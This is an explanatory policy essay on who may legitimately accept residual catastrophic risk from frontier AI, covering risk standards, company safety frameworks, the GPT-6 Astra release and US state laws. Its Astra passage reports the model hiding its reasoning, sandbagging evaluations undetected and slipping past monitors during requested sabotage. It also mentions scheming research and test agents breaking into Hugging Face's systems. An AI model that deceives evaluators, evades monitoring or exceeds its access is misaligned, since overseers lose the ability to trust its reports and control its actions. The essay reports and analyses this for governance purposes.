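# Who may legitimately accept catastrophic risk from AI that cannot be removed

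## What it means to accept a risk that remains

Risk acceptance is a decision, by someone entitled to make it, to go ahead with an activity knowing that it may still do harm. Engineers, regulators and courts have made such decisions for decades about reactors, aircraft and mines, because precautions reduce danger but seldom remove it. The same decision now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, warned that future models might help their users produce biological weapons, or act so independently that people would struggle to control them. A danger on that scale is a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death or worse that nobody can undo or compensate for afterwards. It is also a third-party risk, because it threatens people who take no part in building or using the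 model.

Suppose a developer has finished such a model and applied every safeguard it has. Its engineers removed dangerous material from the training data where they could find it, trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and set up monitoring of what users ask. A patient group with some laboratory skill could still get past the refusals and obtain real help with a pathogen. The engineers can estimate a rough probability of this, but they cannot show that it is low enough, because nobody has settled what would be low enough. Releasing the model exposes the public to this danger, and withholding it deprives the public of whatever good it would have done. Whoever must approve the release before it can happen holds the risk-acceptance authority.

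### How risk management arrives at the decision

Roughly the same steps recur in most risk management standards, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, surveyed for their bearing on AI:

1. Identify the ways the system could cause harm, foreseeable misuse included.
2. Estimate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.
3. Reduce the risk, by changing the design if possible and by guards and warnings if not.
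4. Evaluate what is left against some criterion of how much risk is tolerable.
5. Accept the remainder and proceed, or go back and reduce it further.

Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains with all the chosen safeguards in place. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), the Indian edition of the international vocabulary ISO 31073, it can also include risk that nobody has identified. Engineers' accounts of residual risk therefore cover only the dangers they have thought of.

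Identifying, estimating and reducing a danger is largely technical work, but evaluating it requires a standard of what is tolerable, which experiments cannot supply. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", and safety as freedom from any risk that is not tolerable. Judging a product safe therefore includes a value judgement. Better testing might show that the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, but someone would still have to decide whether that risk is worth taking, considering who would benefit and who might be harmed.

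Even if an organisation fixes its risk criterion at the start, so that evaluation becomes a simple comparison, someone still has to make a value judgement when choosing that criterion. Fixing it early is good practice, since people can easily bend a criterion they choose after seeing the results.

In British nuclear policy, *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, available from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, leaves the final judgement to "the people who have to bear the risks" and not to experts alone, who owe those people the best technical advice they can give. The Open University similarly teaches that scientists measure the risk and society as a whole determines what is tolerable, with no group privileged by right. These principles are clear enough, but society as a whole still needs a procedure for deciding.

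### The risk owner

In the ISO vocabulary, a risk owner is the person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which applies methods from aerospace and nuclear safety to frontier AI, gives the risk owner the choice between accepting a residual risk and spending more to reduce it. The ISO vocabulary covers risks "faced by organizations", and it makes sense for the owner to decide about those, as when a firm builds a warehouse on a flood plain and mostly risks its own stock. But if a firm releases a model with a small chance of starting a pandemic, the lives at risk are mostly other people's, and calling the firm the risk owner doesn't explain why it should be the one to accept that risk.

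Feakins and colleagues seem to give two different answers about who should accept residual risk. They write that the relevant and affected stakeholders, such as regulators, users and developers, need to decide how much to tolerate. Yet one of their examples concerns work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. A new training method cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and Feakins and colleagues suggest that what remains may count as residual risk that the developer accepts. With no arrangement for consulting anyone else, whoever has the model makes the decision.

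### Thresholds and safety cases

A criterion can be a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm above which the activity should not proceed. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, an AI model's risk is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more per year. Other industries often set a second, lower threshold and require that risks between the two be reduced as far as is reasonable. Nuclear regulators define both thresholds numerically.

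AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards. One example is being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Ziosi and colleagues describe a capability threshold as a proxy for risk. It marks the point at which a harm becomes possible, but often leaves out circumstances such as how many people are likely to attempt it. It also triggers safeguards without limiting how much danger may remain once they are in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's references to "acceptable" risk as vague and discretionary.

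Even a proper risk threshold doesn't limit total risk if developers apply it to each model separately. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and each model's risk is just under a limit of 1 in 10 million. If the risks are independent, the combined yearly chance of catastrophe is about 3 in a million, thirty times the limit. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time, and that many developers compare a new model with a rival's or with their own last one. Total risk can therefore keep rising through increases that each look small.

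A developer can assemble its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer tests it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. The system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. The argument must show that the system meets an objective, but it doesn't determine what that objective should be. Regulators typically set the objective where there is regulation, and otherwise developers may pick their own.

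Feakins and colleagues object instead that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the moment of deployment. They point out that aerospace engineers call a system safe because of decisions they took throughout its development, not because the planes they tested didn't crash. If that is right for AI too, someone is already accepting risk when a company picks a design or starts a training run, well before release.

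### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires risk to be reduced until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes the test from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner may stop reducing the risk only when the money, time and trouble needed to avert it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

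This test is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, because a safeguard that costs more than it is worth may still be compulsory. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. No formula exists for cases in between. Inspectors usually compare the precautions with established good practice, which a new technology may not have.

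ALARP would determine when the developer with the pathogen problem may stop adding safeguards, and the developer may have reached that point already. Whether anyone should tolerate the remaining risk is a separate question. HSE also treats it as separate, observing that a risk never disappears entirely unless the activity stops.

Feakins and colleagues raise a harder version of the problem. Risk combines probability with severity, so if the severity of an existential catastrophe is in effect infinite, even a negligible chance of one makes the risk infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this, because a risk owner may deploy once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so it is hard to see how the owner could ever stop reducing the risk. The owner can apply ALARP only after somebody has put a finite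 value on the catastrophe, which is another value judgement.

### Guidance that leaves "acceptable" open

*Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not prescribe a risk tolerance. NIST says organisations should follow any limits set by law or their sector, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where none exist. In frontier AI, this mostly leaves the choice to developers. NIST adds that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease until people can manage the risks "sufficiently". Read strictly, this would halt the developer in the example, but a looser reading leaves open what counts as sufficient. NIST is now revising the framework.

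In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out a similar gap in the EU's AI Act. Article 9(5) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the residual risk is "judged acceptable", but does not fully specify the principles for judging it. Van Lier and her colleagues argue that even after every available safeguard has been used, the remaining risk is acceptable only if there are credible limits on the harm, the decision to tolerate it can be justified publicly, and people can revise their assessment later. The justification depends partly on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. They write about robots that keep learning in use and leave language-model systems to future work, but most of their argument applies to those systems too.

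Van Lier and colleagues' condition about revising the assessment is hard to apply to catastrophic risk. They would introduce robots in stages, as a social experiment that people can adapt or stop when something goes wrong. If an AI model's first serious failure is a pandemic, people would have little chance to do either. Van Lier and colleagues also say that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable.

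### One hundred expected deaths a year

A low probability might seem enough to make a catastrophic risk acceptable. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, the expected toll is 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 100 deaths a year. Spread evenly over eight billion people, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 80 million each.

The average is useful because it puts dangers and benefits on one scale. If the same system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year through better medicine, it would save 900 lives a year on balance, and anyone who counts only expected deaths should release it.

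An AI system that would kill a million people in about one year out of 10,000, and nobody in the other years, would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. An industry whose many separate accidents kill about 100 people annually has the same average. But the standard deviation, which measures how much yearly deaths vary around the average, is about 10 deaths for the industry and about 10,000 for the system.

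The industry can also learn from its accidents and correct itself, although it cannot undo the deaths. With the system, only the catastrophe would expose a mistaken estimate. Twenty years without one would prove very little, because the chance of that is 99.8% if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and still about 90% if it is 1 in 200, which would mean an expected 5,000 deaths a year.

Compensation can also fail after a catastrophe. If 100 people die, their families can sue, and the company or its insurer can usually pay. If a million die, the claims could exceed the company's assets, and insurers, courts and hospitals might all be overwhelmed in the same weeks. If the harm strikes everywhere at once, no unaffected region is left to send help.

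This system would fail the sample threshold given by Buhl and colleagues. Its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is a thousand times too high, and the catastrophe would be a thousand times deadlier than the one in the threshold. But that threshold was only an illustration, and a government that expected large benefits could choose another.

### Disclosure, legal power, moral right and consent

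Suppose the developer publishes its estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, along with its doubts about both figures. This informs people about the risk. A transparency-only regime does no more than that, since it requires developers to disclose risks but lets no one forbid a release. NIST expects documentation of residual risk to inform end users, who can then choose not to use the product, but declining to use a model doesn't protect anyone from a pandemic it helped to start.

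Legal authority is the decision-making power that current law gives a person or body. A developer can have it by default if no statute requires the developer to get permission. The law can also grant it expressly to a regulator. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The law may have been written before anyone imagined the danger, or may not apply in other countries the danger would reach.

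Legitimacy is the moral right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. A government could lawfully approve the release of an AI model and still wrong people abroad, who cannot vote in its elections but could also die if the model helped cause a pandemic.

Consent is agreement by the person exposed, who must know about the risk and have a real option to refuse it. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation normally gives this kind of consent. Widespread use of a technology is weaker evidence of consent. Van Lier and colleagues, drawing on work by Behnam Taebi, distinguish social acceptance from ethical acceptability, because a market or even a majority may accept a technology when the people it affects lack information or realistic alternatives. A decision can also be legitimate without everyone's consent. A parliament that sets a speed limit accepts some road deaths without asking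 each road user, and few people dispute its right to do so.

### Who might decide

Developers know their systems best, and they already decide whether to accept the remaining risk where no law prevents them. Regulators could apply one standard to every company, using specialists who have no stake in whether a system is sold. Legislatures make the laws that give regulators their powers, and voters can replace legislators. The people who would suffer the harm could take part in the decision through referendums, local vetoes or assemblies chosen by lot.

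## How AI developers accept risk on everyone's behalf

A developer mostly follows its own rules when deciding whether to release a frontier model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a company policy on which dangerous abilities to test for, what safeguards those abilities require and who decides. Anthropic (2026) called its framework voluntary when announcing a rewrite in February. At all three companies, the final approval comes from inside the company.

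### From the first test to the signature

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model rated High could make a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and a model rated Critical could open up a new kind with no precedent. By severe harm OpenAI means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A decision on a new model goes roughly like this:

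1. Staff test any model that might plausibly reach a threshold, using a version that hardly ever refuses requests, and write up the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests or for outside experts' opinions.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff report on how severe harm could come about, how well the safeguards work and what residual risk remains.
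4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks".

One person at OpenAI therefore has the authority to accept risk. The board of directors can reverse that person's decision, and one of its committees oversees the process. The advisory group has limited independence because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and may decide without it. In May 2026 OpenAI published another document to show how its practices fit new laws, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

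Anthropic no longer ties its main risk assessment to each release. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report on its deployed models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. The policy's capability thresholds concern help with chemical or biological weapons, AI systems placed where they could commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. Anthropic's own experts draft the report and their colleagues criticise it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees charged with protecting the company's public mission, only after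 deciding.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. Describing an earlier version, Google DeepMind (2025) said that a model reaching a critical level would need a safety case, and that general release would follow only if "the appropriate corporate governance body" approved it. Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's own Launch Review forum approves model releases. The April 2026 version added a section on governance. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section thin and found that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone else.

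### What the companies count as acceptable

OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't say how likely it must be to make a release unacceptable. In 2025, Google DeepMind said developers of a safety case must show they had reduced severe risks to "an acceptable level".

Anthropic instead asks whether the benefits of its models to the world justify their risks. This at least makes the trade-off explicit, and Anthropic promises to publish its reasoning. But a greater risk can pass this test if the expected benefits are also greater, and Anthropic estimates both. When it relies on comparisons with competitors, the benefits it will consider include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy.

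Nobody could tell from these standards whether OpenAI or Anthropic would release the system described earlier, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people.

The SaferAI researchers behind *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* tried to measure how much such documents commit companies to. They took the frameworks of twelve developers and scored each against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion that a company never mentioned got 0%, and exemplary treatment got 100%. One or two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups, two of which bear most directly on accepting risk:

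| | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 39% | 75% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. Almost every developer scored below 10% on setting a risk tolerance. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None of them stated a tolerance that combined how bad a harm would be with how likely it was. Scores for seeking outside guidance or public input when setting the tolerance were almost all zero. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums, which falls well short of public consultation.

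The researchers graded documents, so a company with good habits and sparse paperwork would score badly, and one that ignored its promises could score well. They also deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and they scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. But these limitations don't explain the near-zero scores on consultation, because companies that were asking the public how much risk to accept would have had strong reason to write it down.

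In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers also use the same kind of threshold in different ways. When a model crosses it, some developers stop or don't release the model, while others apply the next set of safeguards. Many leave no safety margin for testing errors or for abilities that users discover later. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use new models internally, although the most advanced systems are often used there first.

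### If a competitor goes ahead

Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow for a rival that takes less care. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These are real constraints, but their baseline is a world that the rival has already made more dangerous. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can easily be more protective. Even when OpenAI does not invoke this clause, its advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

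Anthropic has changed its position more openly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

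Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about models capable enough to automate AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The public would arguably most want someone to stop during a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures. In that case Anthropic makes no firm promise to wait, though it says it would strongly consider pausing.

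If comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe the competition and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

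OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also gets this rating if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI warns that such a model could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

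For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI stopped part of the work. It had already paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. After the 7 August finding, OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet its new security rules but continued others. It held back some large training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

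OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. In the same announcement the company said it believed that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. They included:

- training that made the model refuse 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol
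- stricter refusals and wider monitoring for accounts that OpenAI considered high-risk
- software that checks the model's reasoning and actions, and stops work that looks unauthorised
- access to the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers first, with wider access for defenders later

OpenAI also encrypted stored versions of the model and isolated more of its training and testing. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

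OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, described a remaining problem with monitoring Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that in ordinary tests Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor.

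The reassuring evidence was substantial. In one simulation, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and planted opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But good test results are harder to trust when a model can hide its reasoning and underperform on purpose, and these abilities also weaken the monitoring meant to catch what training missed. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a detailed safety report on the model, to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

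OpenAI's announcements of 1 and 3 September give many such percentages, which show that the safeguards improved. But they include no estimate of how likely Astra is to contribute to severe harm, and readers can't tell from them how much risk OpenAI accepted or how much would have been too much.

### Who outside OpenAI had a say

On 7 August OpenAI said it would work with relevant government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra. Outside testers also tried to get around Astra's safeguards before its release. Months earlier, the company had planned a Frontier Risk Council that would bring in experienced cyber defenders as advisers (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*).

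Testers and advisers can have a lot of influence, because a serious discovery might persuade executives to delay a release, but OpenAI's framework doesn't let them require a delay. Governments may have powers of their own, but under the framework only OpenAI's board can overrule the CEO. The people who run the hospitals, banks and power grids that a cyberattack might hit had no formal role. OpenAI did begin telling the maintainers of one piece of software about two flaws that Astra had found and exploited during testing. The warning helps the maintainers protect themselves, but receiving it doesn't amount to consenting to the release.

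Anthropic gives outsiders a more formal role, but they have no veto here either. It must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. In April 2026, the Trust also gained the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers see a nearly complete report and can publish their disagreements. But they receive it around the time the board does, usually after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic could keep selling the model after a damning review, although the review would embarrass the company.

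### Whether developers should be the ones to decide

Developers have a serious claim to make this decision. They know their models better than anyone else. OpenAI's staff could test Astra with its refusals removed, watch it during training and compare it with earlier versions, and a regulator would have learned of the danger mainly from them. Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI announced its concern and began pausing work within a day, and after a release it can retrain a model, block an account or restrict access without waiting for anybody. Since the company built the product and must repair it when it fails, there is also a case for making it answerable for the decision to sell it.

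Delay also harms people. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. If an outside body took a year to approve each model, some of those weaknesses would stay unfixed.

The developers' knowledge doesn't settle whether other people should have to bear the risk. The need for speed is mostly a reason to let developers stop without permission. A rule could let them pause a model at any time but require someone else's approval before release. Getting approval would take time, but the decision to release Astra was not an emergency like a break-in. A company can take responsibility for a faulty product, but it can't adequately do so for a catastrophe.

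The executives who accept the risk have a conflict of interest, because they also answer for the company's growth. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI companies have strong incentives to downplay risk, because an honest estimate might discourage investors and lead governments to step in. They reviewed earlier versions of five safety frameworks and found that none stated how much residual risk the company considered acceptable. They also noticed that Anthropic had dropped an early promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

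Internal independence can be fragile too. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Other groups took over the team's duties, which included monitoring catastrophic risks. They may do the work just as well, but the change shows that management can reorganise the people who check its decisions. OpenAI was assessing Astra in the same month.

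The companies have built in some checks. OpenAI's employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results. Anthropic shows its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, protects those who report violations and commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. These measures make it harder to hide a bad decision, but the compliance review assesses whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it accepted too much risk. Anthropic can also change the policy with its board's approval, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

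Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a probability with its uncertainty stated, so that others can criticise it and the company can update it. Companies might also object that the figure would be little better than a guess, but publishing it still seems right. A company that finds a risk low enough to proceed has already made some judgement of its size, and the public would learn far more from an estimate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million than from the word "sufficiently".

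The objection that developers have no mandate would remain even if their estimates were perfect and their motives pure. None of the people exposed to Astra's risks chose OpenAI's CEO to accept them, and most cannot remove him. Developers can answer that they act within the law and that elected governments are free to change it. That is a fair defence of their legal authority but a weaker defence of their legitimacy. Anthropic doesn't defend the present arrangement as the right one for the long run. In its policy, it recommends that third parties govern all relevant frontier developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are good enough.

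## AI laws that require disclosure, and government review before release

The first American laws on frontier AI let developers decide whether to release a model but require them to explain how they manage the danger. The first of these was California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as following SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban and gives officials no power to stop a release.

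### What developers must disclose in California

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk
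- publish a report on each new frontier model before giving outsiders access to it
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law also protects employees who report dangers.

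SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Fifty serious injuries is a far lower threshold than mass death, so the law covers many dangers that a society could recover from.

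But the definition only determines what companies must write about. An analysis prepared for the California Assembly noted that an earlier draft of the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The developer with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people could therefore describe that danger accurately, release the model anyway, and still comply with SB 53, provided its own framework allowed the release.

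Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, which gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its framework, misses a required report or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. However, each company writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine per violation is only 0.2% of a year's revenue.

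Detecting violations may be even harder. Before the bill passed, its sponsors dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly recorded this as one of several changes made in response to opponents' concerns. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

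### How New York dropped its ban

New York's legislature originally went further. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act it passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill still fell short of requiring a licence, because developers would decide for themselves whether the risk was unreasonable, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. If a developer judged badly, the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

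Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. The amended version dropped the ban on deployment and the requirement for an annual independent audit (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a faster, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created a state office with power to make rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, because injured people cannot sue under it (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York's developers do not yet have even the disclosure duties (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

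The stated aim of the rewrite was to match California's law, and matching laws spare companies from following two different sets of rules. City & State (2025) called Hochul's first proposal a complete rewrite, reported that legislators at first refused to weaken the bill that much, and relayed the accusation that AI developers were behind the changes. Meanwhile, the White House was threatening to sue states that regulated AI and to withhold their broadband funding. Any of these pressures could have led to the ban's removal, and the public record doesn't show which mattered most.

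The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that such reports matter because regulators cannot act on dangers they don't know about. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and commit to going ahead only if a model meets them. No official has to approve the release, so the developer is still the first to accept the risk. But the European Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

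### What disclosure can achieve

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. The basic reason, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, is that governments need to know what frontier systems can do, and how developers manage the danger, before they can respond. Courts can also use a published framework to judge whether a company was careless. Investors and customers can avoid a company whose reports alarm them. Voters can press for stricter laws, and legislators would know more about what works when they write them.

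There is good evidence that disclosure can change what companies do. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release every year but does not limit emissions. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost stock market value when the government published the first figures in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half in about a decade.

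Some of that fall may have come from changes in how factories estimated their releases, because companies supplied the figures themselves, and some from Congress tightening the Clean Air Act in 1990. The evidence from drinking water is clearer. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts before and after a federal rule required suppliers to give customers annual reports on contamination. They estimated that the rule cut violations of water standards by 30 to 44% among the larger suppliers, which had to mail the reports directly to customers.

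Disclosure probably would not work as well on catastrophic risk from AI. A factory releases a quantity of chemicals every year, which its neighbours can compare with last year's figure or another factory's. A water supplier either breaches a limit or doesn't. An AI developer's report describes a catastrophe that has not happened, and years without one are only weak evidence that the description is accurate. Reports could still improve practices that outsiders can observe, such as how thoroughly a company tests its models.

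The American factories and water suppliers also had to obey other laws. The Toxics Release Inventory added publicity to a system in which officials could already limit pollution, and customers learned from the water reports about breaches of binding standards. Both cases are stronger evidence that disclosure helps alongside regulation than that it can replace regulation.

Disclosure works by letting people react, but they may have no chance to react to a catastrophe. An incident report that arrives 15 days after a model has helped someone release a pathogen may help doctors and police, but it cannot prevent the release. Even a perfect report in advance gives people no way to refuse the risk, so reading it doesn't amount to consent.

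In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of advocacy groups argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, and that the government should set them because companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust (ARI (2026)). The coalition also called for mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". These are advocates' judgements, but the dropped audits in California and New York support their point about verification.

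### Voluntary review by the federal government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to share the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

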